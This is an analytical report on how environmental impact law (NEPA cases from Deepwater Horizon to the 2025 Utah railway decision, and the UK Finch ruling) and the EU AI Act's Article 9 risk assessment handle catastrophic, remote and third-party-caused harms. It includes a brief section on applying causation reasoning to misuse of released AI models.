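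According to the Council on Environmental Quality, the agency had reviewed the environmental effects of the national leasing programme and the Gulf lease sales, and this series of reviews usually included at least two full environmental impact statements. It then relied on "tiering", in which a later review adopts the findings of an earlier, broader one. Tiering avoids duplicate work, but if the broad statement understates a danger, later reviews may repeat the mistake. The agency also had little time to look again, because the law gave it at most 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

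Soon after the explosion, the legal scholar Holly Doremus argued that the 1986 change had at least allowed the omission. In the Center for Progressive Reform article, she concedes that a worst-case analysis wouldn't have stopped the lease. But she argues that if officials had been forced to imagine a spill the size of the *Exxon Valdez* disaster reaching the Gulf's wetlands, they and BP would surely have done more to make the blowout preventers reliable and to plan a response.

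There are two reasons to doubt that the old rule would have made the difference. It governed the contents of an EIS, and the well didn't have one, so the rule could have affected the well only through the earlier statements on leasing. It also applied only if the agency admitted that important information was missing, and the Minerals Management Service seems to have thought that it understood spills well enough.

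The 1986 wording didn't clearly excuse the omission either. In 1979 the Ixtoc I well had blown out in Mexican waters of the same gulf and released around three million barrels. That well was in much shallower water, but its blowout was credible evidence that a blowout could be enormous. In 2010 the Council recommended that the agency analyse the "reasonably foreseeable impacts associated with low probability catastrophic spills", which was more or less what the existing regulation required, and reconsider its categorical exclusions for deepwater drilling. It didn't recommend bringing back the worst-case rule. This is consistent with the view that the 1986 wording didn't excuse the omission, but the Council's review can't settle the question because the Council had chosen not to judge whether the agency's earlier analyses were adequate.

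Tsuda also warns about hindsight. After Hurricane Katrina, regulators seem to have paid too much attention to hurricanes and too little to blowouts, but outside reviewers and environmental groups overlooked blowouts too. Even if the agency had studied every danger its critics later named, there might have been other large ones that nobody named.

The agency would probably have missed the danger anyway. Its use of the exclusion and its trust in the equipment explain the omission better than the 1986 wording does. A worst-case rule might have given response planners a frightening estimate, but even that might not have been enough. BP and the regulator were unprepared even though they already had such an estimate. Separate rules on oil spills required BP to state a worst-case discharge, and its exploration plan gave a figure of 162,000 barrels a day, well above what the well actually released.

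### Agencies that judge their own experiments

The Minerals Management Service was assessing someone else's project, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) looks at two cases in which a government body judged a remote risk from its own research.

The first is Cassini, the probe that NASA launched towards Saturn in October 1997 with 72.3 pounds of plutonium-238 to power its instruments. In August 1999 it was to pass within 500 miles of Earth, at 42,300 miles an hour, to gain speed. If it had come in too low, it could have burned up and spread plutonium through the atmosphere. A failed satellite launch had already scattered 2.2 pounds of plutonium around the world in 1964.

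NASA examined this accident in its EIS. It put the probability at less than one in a million and, on Johnson's reading, predicted about 5,000 extra cancer deaths. Critics of the mission thought the toll could be far higher. The table multiplies each estimate of deaths by NASA's upper limit for the probability and, separately, by an illustrative probability of one in 10,000.

| Who made the estimate | Deaths if Cassini burned up | Expected deaths at one in a million | Expected deaths at one in 10,000 |
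|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 200,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| John Gofman, molecular biologist | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 | Up to 100 |
| Ernest Sternglass, radiological physicist | 40 million | 40 | 4,000 |

A reader who trusts both of NASA's figures would reasonably call the risk negligible, but the probability is the less reliable figure. NASA had put the chance of an accident caused by a software error at three in a trillion, and by an error in the navigation design at seven in ten billion. Cassini passed Earth safely, but a few weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. The missions were different and one loss doesn't establish a probability, but it does make three in a trillion hard to believe.

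Opponents of Cassini had sued under NEPA before the launch. The court found that NASA had carefully considered the possible accidents and health risks, and said that it couldn't "second guess the expertise of the federal agency". NASA did examine the catastrophe, so Cassini isn't an example of a scope gap. The question is whether its estimates were right. But if an agency may set the probability of its own accident, a rule that includes remote disasters may not achieve much, because the agency can include the disaster and then give it a probability too low to matter.

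Johnson's second case is a machine that Brookhaven National Laboratory, a Department of Energy lab on Long Island, started up in 2000 to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a particle of a hypothetical kind of matter. If strangelets exist and have certain properties, one could convert the ordinary matter it touches into the same kind of matter, perhaps after lying dormant for years, until the whole Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across.

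The laboratory's director asked four physicists to look into it. They concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and cited the Moon's survival as further support. Fast-moving iron nuclei from space have been hitting the Moon's surface for billions of years, so if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, it would probably have been destroyed by now. One version of the calculation left "a comfortable margin of error".

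Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, worked out that the calculation showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was at most one in 10,000. The real chance could have been zero, but with a world population of seven billion, a risk at that limit is equivalent to 700,000 expected deaths. American regulators often act against a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. After Kent complained, the physicists revised the limit to one in 100,000 and dropped the word "comfortable". The argument also assumed that iron nuclei were a good enough substitute for gold nuclei, which are more than three times as heavy.

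A second team, in Europe, announced that the collider was safe to run for 500 million years. Kent showed that the team's analysis supported only a weaker claim, that the risk was no more than one in 500 million each year. A machine with that risk could easily destroy the Earth within 500 million years.

Johnson says that no serious commentator thought the collider likely to cause a disaster; Johnson's concern is who judged its safety. According to the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, each of the four physicists either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for his own work. One called the safety question "absurd" during the review. An opponent of the collider sued under NEPA, but the court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, so no judge decided whether the law required the department to examine the danger.

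The difference between the 1978 and 1986 rules would have mattered more here than in the Gulf. Nobody could observe a strangelet, so the missing information could not have been obtained at any reasonable cost. Under the 1978 rule, the department would probably have had to describe the worst case in an EIS and say how improbable it was. Under the 1986 rule, it could have dismissed the scenario as conjecture. Frank Wilczek, one of the four physicists, had called the creation of strangelets "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" but thought a doomsday implausible, so lawyers on either side could have quoted him.

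Johnson doubts that a better EIS would have helped much. NEPA often works by prompting an agency to redesign its project, but the collider's risk was inseparable from the experiment. NEPA can also work by alerting voters and politicians, but they find it hard to take a danger seriously when it sounds like science fiction. Johnson would rather have courts hear suits over catastrophic risks from agencies' own research and judge for themselves whether the risk is acceptable.

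### Should catastrophes have a rule of their own?

Tsuda thinks NEPA already provides a rule for rare disasters, if courts would read it properly. The expected-impact rule depends on probabilities, which agencies estimate mostly from past frequencies, and there is little such data for rare disasters. Tsuda would have agencies consider how far a harm could reach instead. If a project could plausibly damage natural systems on a regional, national or global scale, the agency would always have to consider that damage and presume it significant. To avoid a full EIS, the agency would have to give a rational explanation of why the damage wasn't significant. Tsuda calls this a "bulkhead rule", after the watertight walls that stop one leak from flooding a whole ship. The rule would give agencies a reason to prefer small projects, whose failures they could survive and learn from.

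The legal argument rests partly on NEPA's instruction to "recognize the worldwide and long-range character of environmental problems". It also draws on negligence law, from which courts have borrowed tests for NEPA cases. Under negligence law, people must take more care when their mistakes could kill many others at once.

The 2023 amendments to NEPA weakened part of this argument. Tsuda relied on the Act's requirement that agencies consider "any adverse environmental effects" without qualification, but the amendments limited this to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The rule would also leave out harm that depends on someone else's later act, such as sabotage. Someone would still have to judge likelihood when deciding what is plausible, but the rule would change who has to make the case, which could be decisive for a danger like the strangelet.

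The main objection to any such rule is that it rewards conjecture. The Council said so in 1985, and Aagaard develops the point. It is often unclear which scenario is the worst, since some are too far-fetched to deserve attention and any cut-off needs a judgement about likelihood. Uncertainty is also so common in environmental planning that a rule covering all of it would be unworkable. Agencies would play down unlikely disasters, while opponents would focus almost entirely on them. The two sides would argue over the right worst case instead of planning for the range of possible outcomes. Aagaard would have agencies consider a risk's probability, severity and uncertainty together, and explain how the risk affects their decision.

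The objection is convincing against a rule that requires agencies to consider the worst thing anyone can imagine, but less so against the kind of analysis the court ordered for Galveston Bay, where the accident was easy to describe and the Corps had a model and tide data to start from. Aagaard's remedy also has a problem, because it relies on the good judgement of the same agencies he expects to play disasters down.

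A related dispute concerns cost-benefit analysis, which federal agencies use to evaluate new regulations. Where probabilities are unknown, the White House's 2003 instructions for it, Circular A-4, tell agencies to present several scenarios but say little about how to choose or use them. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, suggests using the environmental regulations' wording on uncertainty as a template. Agencies and courts already know that wording, and many regulations need both an environmental impact statement and a cost-benefit analysis.

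Farber would add some techniques for making decisions without probabilities. One of them takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases that are plausible enough to consider:

score = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and measures the decision-maker's pessimism. Suppose one model of a project predicts $1bn of harm and another predicts $10bn, and nobody knows which is right. An official who sets α at 0.7 would treat the harm as $7.3bn, and one who sets it at 0.3 would treat it as $3.7bn. This makes the value judgement explicit, so a minister or a journalist can question it. But someone must still say which worst case is plausible, so Aagaard's first objection still applies.

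*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) argues that agencies should estimate the probability of catastrophe as best they can. People who say they can't put a number on a danger still act as if they had one when they decide whether to board a plane. The paper also recommends a full explanation in words, because a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss is easy to get wrong, and it argues that agencies shouldn't drop a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. The Cassini figures support the warning about tiny probabilities, but they also show that a bad estimate can look precise.

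Neither proposal is current policy. The Biden administration rewrote Circular A-4 in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the 2003 version reinstated. The environmental regulations whose wording Farber wanted to borrow were rescinded a few months later.

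## How far the causal chain is followed: later projects, accidents and other people's acts

An agency may leave a large, likely harm out of its assessment if another event or another person's decision comes between the agency's action and the harm. A new road causes traffic noise, but it is less clear whether it causes the pollution from a factory that opens beside it ten years later. American courts have often let agencies stop at the first separate decision, while the UK Supreme Court, in one case, followed the chain from an oil well to the burning of the fuel.

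### Fear of an accident

The American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. et al. v. People Against Nuclear Energy et al* (1983), a case about the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 one of the plant's two reactors had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. No dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor recommended evacuating pregnant women and small children, and many residents left for several days. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered letting the undamaged reactor restart, the residents' group People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE) wanted it to study the psychological effects. PANE said people nearby already had anxiety, rashes and ulcers, and doctors, teachers and businesses would avoid the area.

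The NRC refused, and an appeal court ruled against it, but the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NRC. The justices accepted that NEPA covers human health, including mental health, but only where there is a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the harm. The restart would release warm water and low-level radiation, and the NRC had studied both. The residents' distress came from knowing that an accident might happen, and the Court said that a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world". It thought the causal chain was too long, because it ran from the restart to a risk, then to the residents' perception of that risk, and then to their illness.

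It also had practical reasons. Agencies would have to hire psychiatric experts they didn't otherwise need, and they would struggle to distinguish people made ill by fear from people upset at losing a political argument.

The ruling didn't allow the NRC to ignore accidents. In a footnote, the Court called the effects of an actual accident "an entirely different case", and the NRC had already studied several possible accidents at the plant. The Court's refusal to take the severity of the harm into account matters more for catastrophic risks. It gave the example of strict new rules that force hospitals to close. Many patients might die, but their deaths would not be environmental effects, so NEPA wouldn't require anyone to study them. Under the causal test, no amount of damage makes up for a remote cause, whereas a bigger disaster can make up for a smaller chance when an agency weighs probability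 against damage.

The Court quoted Senator Henry Jackson, one of NEPA's main sponsors, as saying that the government didn't intend to "endanger the continued existence or the health of mankind". The Court took this to mean that Congress would protect people by protecting the air, land and water. If that purpose is read more broadly, the deaths in the hospital example fall into a scope gap.

### Harm the agency cannot prevent

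The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) concerned Mexican trucks. A 1982 moratorium had kept Mexican trucking companies from getting new permission to operate inside the United States. In 2001 the President announced plans to lift it. Congress then barred the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration from processing the companies' applications until the agency had issued new safety rules, so the trucks could not enter without those rules.

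In its environmental assessment, the agency counted the exhaust and noise from extra roadside inspections, but not from the trucks' journeys across the country. It attributed the journeys to the President's decision and found that its own rules would have no significant impact. An appeal court thought this was wrong because the agency could easily foresee the trucks' arrival.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The agency had to register any company that met the safety and financial requirements, and it had no power to overrule the President or regulate exhaust, so it could not have acted on a study of the trucks' emissions or on public comments about one. The trucks, and therefore their emissions, could not have come without the rules, but this "but for" causation was not enough.

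This reasoning seems sound for the agency alone, since a study that can't affect a decision is a poor use of public money. But nobody else had to do the study either. *The Supreme Court Decision To Let Mexican Trucks Roll* (Sachs, 2004) explains that the causal question mattered so much because NEPA doesn't apply to the President's actions. The foreseeable emissions went unexamined because the agency that had a duty to assess couldn't keep the trucks out, and the President, who could, had no such duty.

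### Terrorist attacks on nuclear sites

Two appeal courts later disagreed about a harder kind of case, in which a criminal's act links the agency's decision to the harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC maintained that its environmental reviews didn't have to cover terrorism. A power company wanted to store up to 140 casks of spent nuclear fuel at Diablo Canyon, on the Californian coast. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the NRC to study a possible attack on the site and went to court when it refused.

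The NRC gave four reasons for not considering an attack under NEPA. It said that an attack was too far removed from the licence, that nobody could determine the risk, that NEPA no longer required worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2006).

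The judge divided the causal chain into a federal action, a change in the physical environment and an effect. The Three Mile Island case was about whether a physical change was closely enough linked to people's mental health. The Diablo Canyon dispute was about the earlier link, between the licence and the attack, and the court asked only whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative". It had used the same test in 1988 to let the Air Force build an emergency communications network without studying nuclear war. But the NRC was already treating an attack as a serious threat. It was in the middle of a "top to bottom" review of security at nuclear sites and had required plants to plan for sabotage since 1977, so it could not reasonably call an attack too remote to consider.

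The court also rejected the other three reasons. The NRC could study likely weapons, weak points and releases of radiation without putting a number on the chance of an attack. The group wanted to know the range of likely results, so it wasn't demanding a worst-case analysis. Secrecy might justify keeping parts of the study from the public, but not skipping the study, and the Supreme Court had already held that the Navy must carry out reviews even when it can't publish them.

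The NRC wrote a supplemental assessment, but in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011) the Ninth Circuit rejected the group's challenge to it and refused to order a closed hearing at which the group could see the sensitive material.

New Jersey raised the same issue when the Oyster Creek nuclear plant applied to renew its licence for another 20 years. The state wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack. In its brief, the NRC argued that terrorists would be the "superseding cause" of any damage, a term from negligence law for a later act that relieves an earlier actor of responsibility. Roth (2009), writing for the Third Circuit, agreed that the link between the licence and the damage was not close enough. An attack would require a criminal act and a failure by the agencies responsible for preventing it, and the NRC had no authority over the airspace above the plant.

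Superseding cause suits lawsuits better than assessments. A court awarding damages has to decide who is to blame, and it may reasonably put all the blame on the terrorist. But an engineer deciding how far apart to place the casks needs to know what could happen to them, whoever is to blame. The Supreme Court had made a similar point in the Three Mile Island case, warning that a cause too remote for a damages claim is not necessarily too remote for an environmental statement.

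The practical difference between the two circuits was smaller than the split described in Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) suggests, because the Third Circuit had a second ground for its decision. According to FindLaw (2009), the NRC had already addressed the impact of an attack in its general environmental statement on licence renewals and in a supplement about Oyster Creek. Courthouse News reports the court's finding that an attack would do no more damage than a severe accident. So a statement can cover a harm without covering every cause of it. People near the plant could learn how far radiation might spread, but not whether a thicker wall would make an attack less likely to succeed.

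### The Utah railway

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on the Uinta Basin railway went further than its earlier rulings. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile line to connect the basin's oilfields to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, prepared an EIS of more than 3,600 pages on the effects of building and running the railway. The Board noted that the line could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse either. In 2023 an appeal court held that it should have.

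Kavanaugh (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, wrote for five justices that the Board had to study the project in front of it, the railway, including any pollution from it that travelled far or appeared years later. The Board did not have to study drilling and refining, even if it could foresee them, because they were separate projects over which it had no authority. The majority wrote that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation".

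Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts that NEPA calls for a study of the "proposed action", but questions whether this breaks the causal chain. The doubt seems justified, because the phrase identifies the action whose effects the agency must study but does not specify where those effects end. One obvious effect of a railway to an oilfield is that people will sell more oil.

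The other three justices who took part reached the same result on narrower grounds. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), Justice Sotomayor reasoned that the Board had no duty to study drilling or refining because it had no legal power to consider them when it decided on the line. This is close to the reasoning in the 2004 case about Mexican trucks. The majority's reasoning reaches more cases, because it would excuse an agency from studying the drilling a railway would bring even if the agency could lawfully refuse the railway for that reason. Since 2025, an agency can therefore cite its lack of authority over the people who would do the harm, as well as its inability to prevent the harm, which was the test in 2004.

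Schiff and Yates's favourable commentary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, goes so far as to say that the decision ended the modern era of environmental law where NEPA is concerned. The decision still leaves agencies some freedom. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that a future administration could choose to study upstream and downstream projects, and that courts would have to defer to that choice too.

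### The longer chain in Europe

A year before the Utah decision, the UK Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite result in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). A company wanted permission to produce oil for about two decades at Horse Hill in Surrey. Its environmental statement counted roughly 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases from the site, but not the more than 10 million tonnes that would come from burning the oil. The county council accepted the statement and granted planning permission. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the decision.

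The court ruled three to two that the permission was unlawful. Both sides agreed that if the oil was extracted, someone would refine it and burn it, so in the majority's view the refining didn't break the causal chain. Lord Leggatt contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers can turn into so many different things that any estimate of the resulting emissions would be guesswork. The council had no control over refineries or drivers, but it could refuse permission for the wells. It could also lawfully approve them after a full assessment, and the public would then at least know the effect on the climate. Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that burning the fuel was not an effect of the wells and that national government was better placed than a county council to deal with those emissions.

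The British rules implemented the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, which applies to projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, a trigger close to NEPA's. The directive requires an assessment of direct and indirect effects, and a 2014 amendment extended the assessment to the effects expected from a project's vulnerability to major accidents or disasters. For example, a company that plans a chemical works on a flood plain has to describe what a flood could release, even though the company wouldn't cause the flood. Where appropriate, it also has to describe how it would prevent or respond to the release.

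The amendment covers only accidents and disasters that are relevant to the project, which leaves room to argue that a very unlikely one is not. It also doesn't mention sabotage, so a dispute like the one over Oyster Creek could still arise in Europe. To save work, developers may reuse risk assessments they have already done under other EU laws, such as those on industrial and nuclear safety.

The directive's wording explains only part of the difference from the United States, because American regulations also covered indirect effects for most of the period. The judges also had different ideas about what an assessment is for. In the truck case, the US Supreme Court valued public information mainly as something the agency could act on, while the *Finch* majority thought it worth having even if the project went ahead. The American majority in 2025 told judges to let agencies decide how far to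 trace a project's effects, whereas the British majority thought the agreed facts allowed only one answer. Those facts, about Horse Hill, were unusually clear, and nobody could say as confidently how many wells a railway would bring to Utah, or where.

### Foreseeability, control and separate decisions

The rulings are easier to compare when set out by who or what came between the decision and the harm.

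| Case | What came between | Could the reviewer have prevented the harm? | Did the review have to cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island (1983) | Residents' fear of an accident | Yes, by keeping the reactor shut | No |
| Mexican trucks (2004) | The President's decision | No | No |
| Diablo Canyon (2006) | Terrorists | Partly, by refusing the store or changing its design | Yes |
| Oyster Creek (2009) | Terrorists | Partly, by refusing or limiting the licence | No |
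| Utah railway (2025) | Oil and refining companies | Disputed | No |
| Horse Hill (2024) | Refiners and users of fuel | Yes, by refusing permission | Yes |

In practice, an American agency can leave out a harm if it is unforeseeable, if the agency has no relevant power over it, or if it comes from someone else's separate project. Foreseeability alone can't explain the American results, since the appeal court in the truck case had found the traffic foreseeable and the Supreme Court excluded it anyway. Control alone can't explain them either, because the NRC could have spared the residents of Three Mile Island by keeping the reactor shut. At Horse Hill, near-certainty and the power to refuse permission were enough for the harm to count, although other companies would handle the oil.

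There is a good case for stopping somewhere. If a harm needs several further events to happen, its probability is the product of theirs, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a harm depends on five further events, each 80% likely, it follows only about a third of the time. Each step also adds guesswork. An agency that followed every chain to its end would spend much of its effort on the results it knew least about, and in the Three Mile Island case the Supreme Court thought time and resources "simply too limited" for that. Someone else may be better placed to assess the later effects. An official who grants a permit for a particular oil well will know where it is and how much it should produce, while a railway regulator can only guess.

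But the arithmetic supports a cut-off based on probability, not on the number of people involved. The oil from Horse Hill would pass through several companies, but each step was close to certain, so the final outcome was too. The argument that someone else can do the assessment is convincing only if someone else is required to do it, and in the Mexican trucks case nobody else was.

### Other people's use of an AI model

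None of these rulings concerned AI, but their reasoning could be applied to a company that releases a general-purpose model, since harm from misuse depends on what independent users decide to do. Suppose a rule required the company to assess the effects of the release, and a user might attack a city's water supply with the model's help. Under the Oyster Creek reasoning, the attacker would be the superseding cause, and the company could leave the attack out of its assessment. The Diablo Canyon reasoning would make that omission hard to justify if the company already pays staff to look for such users, because the company evidently doesn't regard them as a remote possibility.

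The number of users matters too. Nobody can predict what a particular user will do. But suppose that ten million people use the model and that each has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of attempting such an attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%

An attack can therefore be very unlikely from any one user but more likely than not across all users. An assessor who considers users one at a time would miss this.

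The company's control depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can refuse requests and close accounts. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download and run the model, and the company gives up most of that control, though it still decides whether to publish. The majority in the Utah case might regard the later users as separate decision-makers outside the company's authority, while the *Finch* majority would probably see the decision to publish as enough control. The company could reply that a model is more like steel than crude oil, because it has countless uses and nobody can predict which ones will follow.

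A company would have a weaker case if it argued that a rival would soon release a similar model anyway. The motor carrier agency could say that its study would change nothing because the law required it to register the trucks, but no law requires a company to release a model. The EU's AI Act settles part of the argument for high-risk systems by requiring their providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, even though someone else commits it.

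## What the developer can fix: AI Act checks on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems ("providers") to examine some of the harm that other people could do with those systems. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving technical information to the organisations that use the system ("deployers").

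### What makes a system high-risk

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, and the product needs an outside check before it goes on sale. The second is when the system's intended use appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

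The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says the listed uses can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, says infrastructure is listed because a failure may endanger life and health "at large scale" and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human decision. Systems that profile people don't qualify. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

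For infrastructure, most of the argument is about what counts as a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and its companion documents, published for comment in May, interpret the term narrowly, although they aren't binding. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, a system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the national government has designated the operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Tools used only for cybersecurity don't count.

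The electricity examples in the European Commission's draft *Critical Infrastructure* guidance draw fine distinctions. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if its purpose is to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if its purpose is to let a human operator check the anomalies. The draft also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, on the grounds that there is no direct link between the system and the potential harm, even though it accepts that a malfunction could mislead operators, affect the grid's stability and interrupt the supply. This resembles the American courts' reasoning about causation, except that here the lack of a direct link prevents the assessment from being triggered at all.

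An amendment adopted in July 2026, after the draft came out, may end that exclusion. Under the amendment, AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" count as safety components even if they are only meant to optimise performance, so someone could now argue that the forecasting system qualifies.

### The conformity assessment

A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. They cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets these requirements, has two main versions.

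Annex VI describes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own work:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, complies with the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the system, and the way it plans to monitor it after sale, match the documentation.

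The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system.

Under Annex VII, a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such checks, assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Where necessary, it can access the training and test data, ask for more tests, or run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. It also audits the provider periodically after issuing a certificate.

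The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who gets which version.

| System | Who carries out the check |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied the official technical standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Systems in the other seven areas of Annex III, including infrastructure, hiring and credit | The provider alone |
| AI in products covered by the main list of safety laws in Annex I | Whoever checks the product under its own safety law |

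The Act requires no outside check of software that protects a national electricity grid, but it may require one for a system that infers people's emotions from their faces. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to the other seven areas, taking into account how well internal control is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

An outside check would make the assessment more reliable but not broader, because a notified body tests the system against the same requirements as the provider would. It might catch a provider that had underestimated a risk, but it has no ground to refuse a certificate over a risk that Article 9 doesn't require the provider to examine.

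### Which risks the provider must examine

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text after the 2026 amendments, which did not change this article. The provider must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After the system goes on sale, the provider must also evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring data.

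The Act limits what a provider must assess in several ways, starting with the kind of harm. Recital 55 mentions disruption to the economy as a reason for listing infrastructure systems, but Article 9 covers only health, safety and fundamental rights, which leaves a scope gap in the strict sense. If a blackout closed every factory in a region for a week without hurting anyone, the provider could argue that most of the loss fell outside its assessment.

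The second filter is foreseeability. The Act doesn't define a reasonably foreseeable risk, nor does it expressly include any low-probability catastrophes, as the American regulation of 1986 did. So a provider has to decide for itself whether a failure that has never happened is foreseeable.

The third is purpose. The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions and sales material, which gives it some control over what it must assess. The Act limits this control by also requiring the provider to assess misuse that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants must consider that a manager may let the software reject people automatically, even if the instructions forbid this.

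The last and most unusual filter, in Article 9(3), limits the risks the article covers to those "which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. Read literally, this lets a provider leave out a danger it has found if no redesign or warning could reasonably reduce it, even though such a danger may be the best reason not to sell the system.

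In practice, the filter probably excludes fewer risks than it seems to. Technical information can reduce many risks a little, since a deployer who has read a warning can take precautions. A risk that the provider can only partly reduce stays within the assessment, and the remainder counts as residual risk. The provider also has to examine a risk at least briefly before concluding that nothing will help. The filter matters most for harm that depends on things the provider doesn't control, such as how many customers rely on the same product or what else they have connected to it.

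There is a reasonable case for Article 9(3). The Act is a product safety law, and a manufacturer can't be expected to study every social effect of a technology. Requiring providers to assess problems they couldn't solve would lengthen the documentation without making the product safer. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the case about Mexican trucks. Here too, the argument works only if someone else has to examine what the provider leaves out.

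### When the remaining risk is acceptable

The provider must reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

Article 9(5) requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" and doesn't say who makes that judgement. Under internal control, the provider does. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, may later disagree. The Commission's stricter 2021 draft of the Act would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible".

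The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no method for combining them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found none in the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines. They point out that even "probability" is ambiguous until someone defines the event. For grid software, it could mean the chance that one operator's copy fails in a year, that any copy fails, or that all copies fail together. These probabilities can differ enormously, and a provider could report the smallest without lying.

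Testing has a similar problem. The provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds, but it chooses them itself. They must suit the intended purpose and be set before testing, which makes it harder to change them after a bad result.

### Technical standards

The EU normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

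Most of these standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write them. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The quality management standard covers whether a company has orderly procedures, so it is unlikely to specify how much risk of a blackout is too much.

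The missing standard on risk management must also specify whose risk to measure. The general international standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, in practice usually those of the organisation using the standard. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same approach to AI. For a bank, the risk of an unfair lending system would then be the fines, lawsuits and bad publicity it might bring. If applicants never find out why the bank rejected them, that risk may be small even though the harm to them is large.

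Companies that already use the international standards have an interest in keeping them, since one process could then serve several markets. But the Commission's Joint Research Centre argued in its advice to the standards bodies that Article 9 concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider that measures only the danger to its own business hasn't done what the Act requires. The text of the Act supports this view, and CEN and CENELEC are writing a European risk management standard instead of adopting the international one. Until that standard is finished, providers have little official guidance on this.

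### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 partly makes up for the provider's narrow assessment by requiring some deployers to do their own, called a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they use a system listed in Annex III. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A private company that uses AI to choose between job applicants doesn't normally have to do a FRIA.

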